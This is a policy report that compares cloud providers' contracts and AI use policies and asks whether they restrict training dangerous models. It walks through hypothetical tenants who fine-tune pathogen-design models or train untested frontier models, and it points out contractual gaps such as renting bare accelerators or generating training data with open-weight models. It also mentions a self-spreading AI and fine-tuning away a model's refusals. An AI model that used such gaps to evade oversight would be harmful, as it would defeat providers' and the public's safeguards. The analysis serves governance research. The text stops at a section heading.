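# Cloud AI terms and the training of dangerous models: what providers forbid, what they leave out, and why it matters

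## Cloud computing for AI and the contracts that govern it

Companies that train AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and many rent them, by the hour or under contracts that run for years, from cloud providers, which own data centres and sell computing over the internet. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the few very large providers known as hyperscalers. A customer that runs its own work on a provider's machines is called a tenant. Every tenant accepts a contract, and the hyperscalers publish their standard contracts. These prohibit harmful activities, such as sending spam or breaking into other people's networks, but contain very little about which AI models a tenant may build.

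Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, attribute the common practice of renting computing power to the upfront cost of a data centre for advanced AI, which houses tens of thousands of AI chips, or accelerators. They want governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as aviation rules require airlines to verify passengers and financial rules require banks to verify account holders. Providers can achieve some of the same aims through their contracts without any new law, because they write the contracts and can change them.

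### What training is

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run, copy or alter the model.

Training is the computation that sets a model's weights. In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token (a fragment of text) across an enormous collection of text, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve later predictions. Fine-tuning adjusts existing weights using a smaller set of examples, to give the model a skill, knowledge of a subject or a style of answering. Running the finished model, called inference, does not change the weights.

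Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a model that uses all its weights on every token, engineers commonly estimate it as

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 100 billion weights, pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens needs about 6 × 10¹⁸, a millionth as much. That ratio matters a good deal here, because many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. A tenant who does so starts with abilities that somebody else's pretraining paid for.

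### Three ways to train on a cloud

The way that leaves most to the tenant is to rent accelerators as bare computing. On AWS this means hiring machines through a service called EC2. The tenant picks the software, writes or downloads the training code, loads the data, and can copy the finished weights to wherever it likes. The provider keeps the building, the power, the network and the hardware. AWS advertises that none of its operators has any means of getting into a tenant's EC2 machine on its current design, and slides from AWS (2026) extend the promise to AI accelerators. The company has also written the restriction into its contract terms. (A provider can still learn some things from outside the machine, starting with the bill.)

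A managed training platform, such as Amazon's SageMaker AI, runs the machines for the tenant. The tenant submits a training program and a dataset, and the platform starts the chips, spreads the job across them, handles hardware failures and shuts everything down at the end. The tenant still chooses the model, code and data and still ends up with the weights, so it mostly delegates the work of operating the machines.

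The tenant gives up much more with a hosted fine-tuning service, such as Amazon Bedrock. The provider hosts an existing model and runs the training itself, while the tenant sends examples and adjusts a few settings. Under the AWS Service Terms of 11 May 2026, the tenant gets exclusive use of the customised model (section 50.12.4) but may not try to extract model weights from Amazon's AI services (section 50.11), so it can use the model only through Amazon.

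Hosted services used to offer only light fine-tuning of someone else's model, but that is changing. In December 2025, Amazon (2025) introduced Nova Forge, which lets companies build their own variants of Amazon's Nova models by adding proprietary data early in training. Customers still train under Amazon's terms and from Amazon's starting point, but data added at this stage can shape much more of the resulting model.

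### The layers of contract

A cloud customer's obligations come from several documents, and accepting the top-level agreement means accepting the rest. For example, a company might open an ordinary AWS account, train its own model on rented chips, and also use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through Bedrock.

The AWS Customer Agreement, in the version of 1 June 2026, takes effect when a customer clicks to accept it or first uses a service. An account requires only a valid email address and a means of payment. Section 2.2 makes the customer responsible for ensuring that "Your Content", and the customer's use of it, comply with the law and with AWS's "Policies". Section 12 defines "Your Content" to include computational results that a customer derives from its material by using the services. Newly trained weights seem to fit that definition, so the duty would apply to the model as well as its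 training data.

Section 11.2 incorporates the Policies by reference, and section 12 lists them. The Service Terms and the Acceptable Use Policy are the two that matter here. The Service Terms contain rules for every service and rules for particular products. They prevail if they conflict with the Customer Agreement, but the Customer Agreement prevails over the other Policies. AWS revises the Service Terms often. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms*, a tracker that archives each change, had captured 26 versions by October 2026, the latest dated 13 October. Many of the changes it describes add a product to a list or adjust the rules on reservations and billing, but section numbers from May might no longer match the current text.

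The AWS Acceptable Use Policy applies to all services and dates from 1 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It lists six short prohibitions and does not mention AI.

AWS put its AI rules in a separate document, the AWS Responsible AI Policy of 13 January 2025, which applies to the AI and machine-learning services that AWS provides. The policy is easy to miss because it is neither among the Policies that the Customer Agreement defines nor in *Legal*, AWS's index of its legal documents. It binds the tenant through section 1.23 of the Service Terms, a single sentence that requires anyone using those services to comply with it.

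A tenant who uses Claude on Bedrock also agrees to Anthropic's terms. Under section 50.12.1 of the Service Terms, using another company's model on Bedrock means agreeing to the terms for that model, which AWS collects in *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. For Claude, these are Anthropic's Commercial Terms of 18 August 2025, which incorporate its Usage Policy. How demanding the terms are depends on the model's maker. For the Qwen models of the Chinese company Alibaba, the same page mostly links to each model's public licence.

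Microsoft's terms are structured similarly, except that its acceptable use policy is part of its online services terms rather than a separate document.

| Layer | AWS | Microsoft | Tenants it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer agreement | Customer Agreement | The customer's licensing agreement | All |
| Service terms | Service Terms | Terms for online services | All, with extra rules for particular products |
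| Acceptable use policy | Acceptable Use Policy | Section within the terms for online services | All |
| AI use policy | Responsible AI Policy | Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct | Those using what the provider counts as an AI service |
| Third-party model terms | The model maker's terms, as listed for Bedrock | Separate terms for non-Microsoft products | Those using another company's model |

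AWS can change its rules faster than Microsoft can. Under section 10 of its Customer Agreement, AWS can alter the agreement or any Policy by posting a new version, which generally takes effect at once. Microsoft keeps its terms fixed for the length of a subscription, except for terms covering new features. A new rule about training would therefore generally apply to AWS customers on standard terms as soon as it was posted, but to many Microsoft customers only when they renewed.

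### Dangerous models and silent contracts

In the rest of this report, a dangerous model is one that could contribute to mass casualties or comparable harm, through misuse or through its own actions. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would qualify because of its potential for misuse. A model that spreads from computer to computer and resists removal could qualify because of its own actions; Heim and colleagues give a worm-like AI system as an example of something a provider might have to switch off. The definition does not depend on size. Heim and colleagues focus on frontier systems, the most capable ones, because these need so much computing that few customers can be building them. A small model fine-tuned from open weights for a narrow and lethal purpose could also be dangerous, but its computing use would hardly stand out.

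The definition also leaves out what the tenant intends. A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist group might train much the same weights.

A contract is silent on conduct that no clause names, but a general clause may still cover it. Suppose a tenant rents accelerators and fine-tunes an open-weight biology model to propose more transmissible viruses. The AWS Acceptable Use Policy doesn't mention training, models or biology. Its clause on illegal activity would apply if a law forbade the work, and its clause against encouraging "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm" might apply if the tenant meant to help an attacker. It would be much harder to apply either clause to a tenant who acts only out of curiosity, breaks no law and plans to put the weights online, though a lawyer could argue for it.

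AWS could still act. Section 4.1 of the Customer Agreement allows it to suspend a tenant whose use it reasonably determines poses a security risk to any third party, and section 5.2 allows it to end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. But because the terms don't cover the model, the tenant has made no commitment about it in advance, and AWS has to find grounds for acting after somebody notices the problem.

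### Who rents from whom, and on what terms

Anthropic's arrangements are the best documented, because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes its figures from the amended prospectus of 2 November 2026. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft by June 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Together, these minimums are about 31% of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure it has signed for. When it announced the Amazon deal, Anthropic called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider" and said the deal would provide up to five gigawatts of new capacity to train and run Claude.

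The rest of the money goes to companies other than the hyperscalers. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a six-year agreement with Volta. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes another deal, disclosed in SpaceX's prospectus, in which Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The sums have also climbed quickly. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that an earlier, confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, put the plan at $518 billion or more over a decade with six partners.

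Less public information is available about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Heim and colleagues noted its partnership with Microsoft in 2024, and the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put its total computing commitments at $750 billion in September 2026. Google trains its Gemini models on its own machines, so it doesn't need an outside cloud provider.

Private contracts also govern deals of this size. Under the published Customer Agreement, a tenant can close its account at any time but still owes for capacity it has reserved. According to Sean, Anthropic can cancel its agreement with Amazon only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. The Service Terms contain signs of other private contracts. They apply under the Customer Agreement "or other agreement with us", and they equate "Your Content" with "Company Content" and "Customer Content", two terms that the published agreement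 never uses.

Outsiders mostly cannot read these contracts. AWS's definition of its confidential information includes the content of any negotiations with a customer and the fact that they took place. Section 11.9 of the Customer Agreement requires the customer to keep this information confidential until five years after the agreement ends. The Service Terms impose a duty of confidentiality on customers whose own agreement has no such provision and who have not signed a separate confidentiality agreement. Securities law requires some disclosure, mainly of sums, dates and grounds for cancellation, but the results are uneven. As capefearadvisors points out, a $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and the cloud company CoreWeave appears in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of its filings with the US securities regulator.

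A negotiated agreement might put conditions on what Anthropic or OpenAI may train, or it might remove restrictions that bind everyone else, and the published terms don't show which. They are much better evidence about the customer who signs up online, because section 11.2 makes the Customer Agreement and its Policies the entire agreement between that customer and AWS. AWS may also know little more about that customer than an email address and a card number.

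## What the published AI policies cover and forbid

Each hyperscaler's acceptable use policy applies to every customer, but its AI use policy covers only what the provider counts as an AI service. A customer who trains a model on rented accelerators may therefore never be subject to the AI use policy.

### Which services count as AI services

AWS applies its Responsible AI Policy to the "artificial intelligence and machine learning Services, features, and functionality" that it provides, including other companies' models. The policy calls these "AI/ML Services" but doesn't list them. Section 50.1 of the AWS Service Terms has a list, but it defines a different term, "AI Services". In the version of 11 May 2026, the list has 33 entries, including Bedrock, Nova Forge and Amazon's own Nova and Titan models. It leaves out EC2, the service that rents out bare machines. It also leaves out all of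 SageMaker AI, the managed training platform, except the "model customization agent". AWS keeps adding to the list. A later text archived by ConductAtlas adds a financial operations agent and keeps the same phrase about SageMaker AI.

The Responsible AI Policy probably covers a tenant who trains a model on SageMaker AI, even though AWS's list of AI Services omits the platform. The tenant would escape the policy if that list also defined "AI/ML Services", the phrase the policy uses, but the phrase is wider and explicitly includes machine learning, which is what SageMaker AI is for. AWS also had a practical reason to leave the platform off the list, whatever it thought about responsible use. The ban on extracting weights from an AI Service would make no sense for SageMaker AI, since a tenant who trains its own model there is supposed to leave with the weights.

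The policy probably doesn't apply to rented accelerators. EC2 supplies computing power, and the tenant supplies the software, whether that is a weather simulation or a language model. AWS could argue that a machine full of AI chips is a machine-learning "functionality", but courts commonly read an unclear term in a standard contract against the company that wrote it, and AWS could easily have written "any use of the Services for AI".

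Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (version 2.0, 1 April 2025) binds customers of "Microsoft AI Services". Microsoft's *Summary of Changes*, a log of amendments to its licensing terms, records a related definition from June 2026, "Microsoft Azure AI Services", which is meant to apply certain rules to all Azure services that incorporate AI. Its examples of these rules concern technical documentation, services that require registration, and Bing search. Neither term fits a virtual machine with accelerators well, because the machine doesn't incorporate any AI until the customer installs some.

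It is less clear whether Microsoft's AI policy covers Azure Machine Learning, the company's managed training platform, and a tenant could argue either way. A service with that name incorporates AI in the ordinary sense of the words. But Microsoft's Azure terms of September 2026 list the platform separately from "Microsoft AI Services", and its entry deals only with Nvidia's software and the licences of other companies' models.

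The June revision did settle whether the code covers other companies' models on Microsoft Foundry, the platform where Microsoft offers hosted models. Those that Microsoft doesn't sell itself remain "Non-Microsoft Products", but they now count as Microsoft AI Services under the code. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), an analysis by a licensing consultancy, the code had previously applied only to Microsoft's own AI services and the models it sold directly. A tenant who uses an open-weight model from Foundry's catalogue now has to follow the code, but probably wouldn't have to if they downloaded the same weights from another website onto a rented Azure machine.

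Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has the narrowest scope. It governs a customer's "interactions with generative AI" in Google products that refer to it. Someone who pretrains a model on rented accelerators isn't interacting with generative AI in a Google product, since the only AI involved is their own. The policy may not cover managed training either. Google Cloud's main AI platform, Vertex AI (now called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to the *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*), offers both hosted models and tools for customers to train their own. Even if the platform's terms refer to the policy throughout, a custom training job is hard to describe as an interaction with Google's AI.

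| Document | Rented accelerators | Managed training platform | Hosted models and hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Acceptable Use Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS Responsible AI Policy | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Microsoft acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft Code of Conduct | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
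| Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | No, on an ordinary reading | Doubtful | Yes, where the product's terms refer to it |

### What the lists prohibit

Together, the six documents contain 88 prohibitions that apply to a provider's cloud or AI services in general, which the table below sorts by subject. "Output" prohibitions cover what a tenant generates, depicts or distributes. "Use" prohibitions cover purposes or effects, such as fraud or unlawful surveillance. "Interference" prohibitions cover attacking a system, extracting things from it or bypassing its safeguards. A "training" prohibition would restrict which models a tenant may build or how the tenant may build them.

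| Document | Outputs | Uses | Interference | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Acceptable Use Policy (July 2021) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| AWS Responsible AI Policy (January 2025) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Microsoft acceptable use policy (August 2026 text) | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Microsoft Code of Conduct (April 2025) | 15 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 34 |
| Google Cloud Acceptable Use Policy (October 2026 text) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
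| Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024) | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| All six | 34 | 40 | 14 | 0 | 88 |

Some of these placements are judgement calls, and another reader might move about ten entries between the outputs and uses columns. For example, Google words its ban on violating other people's rights as a ban on content, but the example it gives is using personal data without consent, so the ban is listed here under uses.

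Only one entry has much of a claim to the training column. In its acceptable use policy, Microsoft forbids customers to use an online service "to replicate product functionality". A tenant who trained a close substitute for a Microsoft model on Azure might break that rule. The test is resemblance to a Microsoft product, though, so a harmless imitation could fail it and a dangerous model unlike anything Microsoft sells would pass. (The providers' bans on training rival models with their own models' outputs are in other documents and protect the same commercial interest.)

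Microsoft has detailed training rules for one kind of model, those that produce synthetic voices. The rules are among the extra requirements for particular services, which the table leaves out. If a customer lets members of the public create synthetic voices, Microsoft requires it to ensure that each person trains a model only on their own voice. The recordings must be new, and the customer must generate a fresh script for each session so that nobody can submit old audio of somebody else. People must also be able to withdraw their voice from the training data and the model. Microsoft can evidently write training rules that restrict data, require consent and use a technical control to enforce both, and it wrote these to prevent impersonation.

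Elsewhere, the code mentions training in a "limited exception" that lets customers collect and generate otherwise banned content to train or test safety systems. Without this exception, a company could hardly build a filter for extremist material, because it would need examples of the material.

The lists are most detailed about harm to identifiable people. Half of the 18 use restrictions in Microsoft's code concern tracking people, recognising their faces or inferring their traits and emotions. One reason is that Microsoft made the code by merging earlier codes for generative AI, face recognition and synthetic speech, and designed it partly to fit emerging regulation such as the EU's AI Act. AWS covers many of the same uses in far fewer words.

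Both companies also require customers to take certain steps. AWS requires customers who use its AI services for consequential decisions, such as medical diagnoses or hiring, to evaluate the risks and ensure suitable testing and human oversight. Customers of its AI services must also tell AWS, on request, what they intend to use them for. Microsoft requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously". A customer who uses a Microsoft AI service to build a system that acts with little or no human intervention must also let people monitor it and intervene, and must add controls to handle its failures. Nothing else in the six documents comes as close to addressing the worry about models that are dangerous through their own actions. But the requirement doesn't apply to a company that pretrains its own model on rented chips and then lets it act.

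### Weapons and malware

None of the six documents contains the words "biological weapon", "chemical weapon" or "nuclear weapon". The AWS Responsible AI Policy has one clause on weapons, which forbids using AI services to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control. The clause is aimed at autonomous weapons, such as a drone that chooses its own targets. An AI model that helps somebody design a pathogen doesn't perform the lethal function itself, and a human would be in control throughout.

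Neither Microsoft's code nor its acceptable use policy mentions weapons, but the code prohibits content that encourages terrorist activities or offers aid to a terrorist organisation. That would cover a hosted model giving bomb-making advice to a known group, but it applies less clearly to a lone graduate student with no organisation or cause.

Google's generative AI policy comes closer to the problem. Its example of content that facilitates illegal activity is "instructions for synthesizing or accessing illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services". Nerve agents are illegal almost everywhere, and many countries regulate who may hold the most dangerous pathogens, so a recipe for either would seem to qualify. The example also covers a recipe for amphetamine. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy prohibits assisting in the unlawful use of weapons, but that clause applies only to the use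 of Google Maps Platform, not to customers who rent thousands of accelerators.

The providers say more about malware, but their rules differ. Google forbids generating content that facilitates malware, so a customer can break the rule before anyone runs the program. Its acceptable use policy, which also covers rented machines, prohibits distributing viruses and worms. Microsoft bans distributing malware on all its online services. Its code also prohibits content, but only content that supports "unlawful active attacks or malware campaigns". That wording leaves room for security researchers, who write hostile programs to study them. AWS doesn't use the word "malware" in either policy. It relies on its acceptable use policy's ban on violating the security, integrity or availability of any computer or network, which most naturally describes an attack.

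### Rules that come with somebody else's model

The hyperscalers' platforms have explicit rules about biological and chemical weapons, but these come from the companies that make the models. Microsoft publishes supplementary terms for several of the models it sells through Foundry. The June 2026 terms for Meta's Llama models ban using them to "facilitate, or assist in the planning or development of" anything that could kill or injure people. The clause also covers military and nuclear applications, and materials or activities subject to the US statutes on biological weapons (1989) and chemical weapons (1997). A customer who uses Llama on Foundry accepts a much more specific restriction than any in Microsoft's own policies. Meta can enforce it directly, although the customer's contract is with Microsoft.

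Restrictions vary by model maker. Black Forest Labs, best known for image generators, forbids customers to distribute or transfer its models for purposes that export laws prohibit, which its terms say include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Customers may modify the models only as far as the service allows or the company authorises. Customers who use Grok must follow a separate policy from its maker, xAI. The supplementary terms for Mistral's models prohibit unlawful use, extracting the model and bypassing its moderation, but have no clause on weapons. Someone with bad intentions could choose the model with the weakest terms, although Microsoft's code would still apply.

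On Amazon Bedrock, the terms for Claude require customers to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and their use of the service. Anthropic can suspend a customer who violates its Usage Policy. AWS may also share information with a model's maker about a customer's use of the model, though not the customer's content. If the customer fine-tunes the model on Bedrock, however, the maker cannot access the customised version under section 50.12.4, even though it is the company with the most reason to check how its model has changed.

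These rules also depend on where a tenant gets the model. If a tenant downloads Llama's weights from the internet and fine-tunes them on a rented Azure machine, Meta's public licence still binds the tenant. But Microsoft's supplementary terms for the hosted version do not apply, and the tenant has made Microsoft no promise about weapons. Microsoft can also now change the terms for hosted models less visibly than before. SAMexpert points out that in June 2026 Microsoft moved them from its formal licensing terms to a documentation page, which it can edit without recording the edit in its monthly change log.

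### Four tenants

The table applies the clauses to four hypothetical tenants on standard terms. The first pretrains a frontier-scale model on rented accelerators and does no safety testing. The second fine-tunes an open-weight biology model on rented accelerators to help make a dangerous pathogen. The third tries to do the same through a provider's hosted fine-tuning service, and the fourth asks a hosted model to write malware. For each case, the table gives each provider's clearest applicable clause and when the tenant would break it.

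| Tenant | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested frontier model, rented accelerators | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Pathogen model, rented accelerators | Acceptable Use Policy, illegal activity: when the work breaks a law | Acceptable use policy, use prohibited by law: when the work breaks a law | Acceptable Use Policy, illegal activity, including terrorism or violence: when the work breaks a law |
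| Pathogen model, hosted fine-tuning | Responsible AI Policy, harming individuals or circumventing safety filters: when the training job starts | Code of Conduct, harmful content: when the tenant uploads its examples | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, regulated substances: when the model first gives such instructions |
| Malware from a hosted model | Acceptable Use Policy, computer security: at the attack, arguably sooner | Code of Conduct, active malware: when the model writes code for a real attack | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, malware: when the model writes the code |

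The company with the untested frontier model would not violate any of these lists while training it. The testing duties that AWS and Microsoft impose apply to decisions and applications that use their AI services. Even a tenant who trained on SageMaker AI, and so probably came under the Responsible AI Policy, would have no duty to AWS to evaluate the new model's safety.

Microsoft and AWS each have a clause about physical danger, but neither covers the training of dangerous models. Microsoft restricts uses in which the failure of an online service could lead to death, serious injury or severe damage. AWS states in section 50.6 of its Service Terms that its AI services are not intended for hazardous environments or critical systems. Both clauses are about harm caused by a cloud service failing, for example in a hospital or a power station. In a successful training run, the service works as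 intended and the danger comes from the model it helped produce. If that model later broke into other people's computers from the provider's machines, the break-in would be the first breach of contract, under the ordinary clauses on computer security.

Whether the providers' terms forbid training the pathogen model on rented accelerators depends almost entirely on whether doing so is illegal. The AI use policies probably don't apply, and Microsoft's acceptable use policy has no separate clause on violence. Google prohibits illegal activity, including terrorism or violence that can cause death, which clearly covers preparations for an attack if those preparations are a crime. AWS's clause on violence applies whether or not the conduct is illegal, but it covers threatening, inciting, promoting or actively encouraging violence, so a group that quietly trained a model on AWS for its own use would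 not obviously break it.

These clauses all restrict the use of the provider's services. A fine-tuned biology model may be small enough to run on a single workstation, so after training it the tenant can copy the weights, close the account and do the harmful part without using the cloud. If no law forbade the training, the provider's contract may never apply to the harmful conduct.

Hosted fine-tuning gives the provider much better grounds for finding a breach. Microsoft's content rules cover both the inputs and outputs of a hosted model, and they prohibit "processing" content in ways that can cause harm. Uploading a set of examples on making a pathogen more transmissible would therefore seem to break the rules even before training starts. With AWS, the customer's purpose might be enough to breach the ban on using AI services to harm individuals. AWS also forbids customers to "intentionally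 circumvent safety filters and functionality". Training a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse might breach this clause, since the model's trained habit of refusing is arguably part of its safety functionality. However, AWS seems to have written the clause with prompts in mind, and a customer might reply that AWS sells fine-tuning as a way to change how a model behaves.

Google's policy is less effective here than its mention of synthesis instructions suggests. It prohibits generating or distributing harmful content, so the tenant clearly breaks it when the tuned model produces a protocol, but it is less clear whether uploading the examples is already a breach. Google may also make exceptions for scientific purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. An attacker would have good reason to request the same exception that a vaccine developer would need.

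Malware is the easiest case for all three providers, and their policies differ mostly in when the customer breaches them. A customer who has a Google model write ransomware breaches Google's policy as soon as the model produces it. Under Microsoft's code, a breach depends on whether the program supports an actual attack. AWS would probably have to show that the customer was using its services to violate somebody's security, though tricking the model into cooperating would itself be an earlier breach. If the model were Claude, Anthropic's terms would apply too.

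The two pathogen cases differ in the service the tenant chose. The aim, the data and perhaps the starting model could be the same in both, but the tenant who rented accelerators would face fewer restrictions and could keep the weights.

### How far the broad phrases stretch

A provider that wanted to act against a dangerous training run would try the several vague clauses in these policies as well as any that explicitly mention such training.

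AWS prohibits customers from using its services to promote or actively encourage "violence, terrorism, or other serious harm". Lawyers often read a general phrase at the end of a list as limited to things like those before it, but even on that reading an engineered epidemic would count as serious harm. The verbs are harder to satisfy, as they are with the group that trains in secret. A developer who released a model and invited people to misuse it would be encouraging harm, but one who released it with a warning, hoping nobody would misuse it, could truthfully say they had discouraged harm. The clause doesn't cover carelessness. AWS could argue that making a weapon available "promotes" violence whatever the accompanying message, but the next verb, "actively encourage", suggests that the drafters meant something more deliberate. Wording like that in Meta's terms for Llama would change the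 result, because it covers facilitating an attack or assisting in its development, which someone can do without urging anybody to carry it out.

The Responsible AI Policy uses broader wording, forbidding customers to use AI services to "harass, harm, or encourage the harm of individuals or specific groups". On a sensible reading, this covers an attacker who fine-tunes a model on Bedrock as part of a plan to kill people. But "to harm" still describes a purpose, and a company that trains an untested model, however recklessly, has no such purpose.

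Google's acceptable use policy, which applies to rented machines, prohibits distributing viruses, worms, hoaxes, corrupted files and anything else of a "destructive or deceptive nature". If a tenant trained a model to spread itself between computers and put the weights online from a Google server, Google could plausibly argue that the weights are a destructive item. The argument is weaker for a biology model, because everything else on the list is itself harmful or misleading, while a biology model harms nothing until a person acts on its answers. The argument also requires the tenant to distribute the weights, so it would not cover training a model in private.

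Microsoft's code has the broadest wording. It forbids customers from using the company's AI services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". The customer need not intend harm, and the word "can" means that possible harm is enough. Read literally, this would forbid almost every use, since even an AI that writes spreadsheets can help a customer embezzle money. The rule therefore needs an implied limit, perhaps that the harm must be serious and reasonably foreseeable. Under most such limits, a tenant who taught a hosted model to design pathogens would be in breach, even if they did it only out of curiosity. A company that trained a powerful model without testing it might also be in breach, provided that it used a service the code covers. For a tenant on Azure Machine Learning, whether training an untested frontier model breaches the code could thus depend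 on whether the platform is a "Microsoft AI Service".

A phrase this broad is more useful to Microsoft than to anyone trying to obey it. Microsoft may restrict access to an AI service as soon as it has a reasonable basis to believe that a customer has violated the code. The code leaves loss of access to Microsoft's sole discretion, so Microsoft doesn't have to settle what "society" means first. But a biologist can't tell from the phrase which experiments are acceptable, and a company with a very large training budget could read it without learning that it ought to test its model.

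The code is also easier to change than Microsoft's other terms, because customers must comply with whichever version is current. Microsoft could add a rule against training dangerous models at any time, and it would apply to people who fine-tune hosted models on Foundry even before their subscriptions renew. To cover customers who rent accelerators, Microsoft would have to either widen the code's scope as well or put the rule in the acceptable use policy, which already applies to them.

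## The clauses that do restrict training or a type of computing

The providers' general policies contain no rule against training a dangerous model, but other parts of their terms restrict training, mostly to stop customers from copying the providers' own models. AWS and Microsoft also ban cryptocurrency mining on every machine they rent out.

### Training on a provider's outputs

All three hyperscalers restrict distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one using examples the existing model wrote. Distillation can save a developer a great deal of money. A rival could use it to acquire, for ordinary usage fees, some of the abilities the first company paid for in pretraining.

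Section 50.5 of the AWS Service Terms bars customers from using its AI Services to produce material "for the express purpose of training" a model. The same sentence bans developing a "substantially similar" model or service. The only exception is for whatever the AI service itself allows. It isn't clear whether the first ban is also limited to similar models, but the grammar suggests that it isn't. If so, a shop that has Claude on Bedrock write a thousand made-up customer complaints to train a small program that sorts its email has broken the rule, unless Bedrock permits this use.

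Whether the AWS clause applies depends on the customer's purpose when generating the content. A company might run a support chatbot on Bedrock for a year and then decide to train a model on the transcripts. Because the company wouldn't have generated the transcripts for that express purpose, section 50.5 probably wouldn't apply, although the model maker's own terms might.

Microsoft's rule is narrower. Under the June 2026 text, customers may not use its generative AI services for the express purpose of creating synthetic training data for models with "substantially similar functionality to a Microsoft AI service". They also may not direct or enable anyone else to do so. Microsoft exempts anything expressly permitted by its terms for Azure Direct Models, a group of models on Foundry. Customers may also use outputs as inputs to "dynamic AI models or systems". That probably means passing one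 model's answer to another while both are running, which changes no weights.

Google has two overlapping rules. Section 17(a) of Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (version of 28 July 2026) forbids customers from using an AI service or its output to develop "a similar or competing product or service". Section 17(b) forbids using output to replace a Google model or to create or improve a similar one. Customers may still use output to modify Google's own models where a service offers fine-tuning or distillation. Google has added distillation to this exception since the December 2025 terms, which mentioned only fine-tuning. Google may immediately suspend a customer it suspects of violating either rule.

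Section 17(a) doesn't apply to Google's managed AI platform, formerly Vertex AI, as long as the customer doesn't use a "Google Pre-Trained Model", which means one that Google trained and has not released openly. A company may therefore train a direct competitor to Gemini on Google's platform if it doesn't use Gemini to do so. Google Cloud doesn't explain the exception, though competition law is one possible reason for it. The terms call what such a company builds a "Customer Model", so Google's lawyers did consider customers who train their own models. Google claims no ownership of these models except for any Google intellectual property they contain, and it disclaims all liability for their use.

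| Clause | What triggers it | What it exempts | Why a model trained on other data escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, section 50.5 | Generating content with an AI Service for the express purpose of training | Whatever the AI Service permits | No AI Service generated the data |
| Microsoft, "Use of Content for Training" | Generating synthetic data to train something much like a Microsoft AI service | Uses permitted for Azure Direct Models; inputs to "dynamic" systems | No Microsoft service generated the data |
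| Google, section 17(a) | Using an AI service or its output to develop a similar or competing product | The managed AI platform, if the customer uses no Google Pre-Trained Model | The exception covers the platform, and rented accelerators are not an AI service |
| Google, section 17(b) | Using output to replace a Google model or build a similar one | Modifying Google's models through fine-tuning or distillation | The customer used no output |

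None of these rules applies to the tenant who fine-tunes an open-weight biology model to help make a pathogen, if the training data consists of published virus sequences and laboratory papers. If the tenant has Claude on Bedrock write the training examples, AWS's rule could apply on its wider reading, whatever the finished model is for. The equivalent rules at Microsoft and Google would probably not apply, because a model for designing viruses isn't much like the products those rules protect. The tenant could avoid AWS's rule by having an open-weight model write the examples on the same rented chips.

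Google once used much broader wording for consumers. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), dated 14 March, barred people from using the products concerned to "develop machine learning models or related technology". The rule had no exceptions and no test of similarity or purpose. Read literally, it stopped a student from asking for help with a bug in a machine learning homework project. It also covered dangerous models, but only if their developers used one of the products. A hyperscaler could hardly use this wording for rented accelerators, since it would forbid what many customers rent them for.

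Google added a section of use restrictions for its AI services to its cloud terms on 5 June 2023 and revised it at least three times in 2024, according to the Google Cloud change log. Google evidently pays attention to rules about training when its own products are at stake. Under its strictest training rule, customers who use Google Search to supply a model with current information may not "train on, or otherwise learn from" the results, even if the model they train doesn't compete with anything Google sells.

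### Extracting weights

All three providers forbid stealing a model's weights, which is a more direct way to copy the model than imitating its outputs. The AWS ban covers attempts, applies to the customer's own users, and extends to reproducing the training data of AI services. Microsoft's acceptable use policy and generative AI terms both prohibit exfiltrating weights. Google Cloud bans extracting any component of its AI services or their models, and gives the example of using prompts to discover training data.

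These bans protect a commercial asset, but they also matter for safety. Someone who stole the weights of a frontier model could fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, then run it where no provider could monitor it.

The bans don't stop a tenant from releasing a dangerous model of its own, however. A company that trains a model on rented accelerators can copy the weights to another country or publish them for anyone to download. The provider's ban on extraction covers the models inside its services, and the tenant's model isn't one of them. (One tenant who stole another's weights would break the ordinary rules against unauthorised access.)

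### Whose data, and who pays

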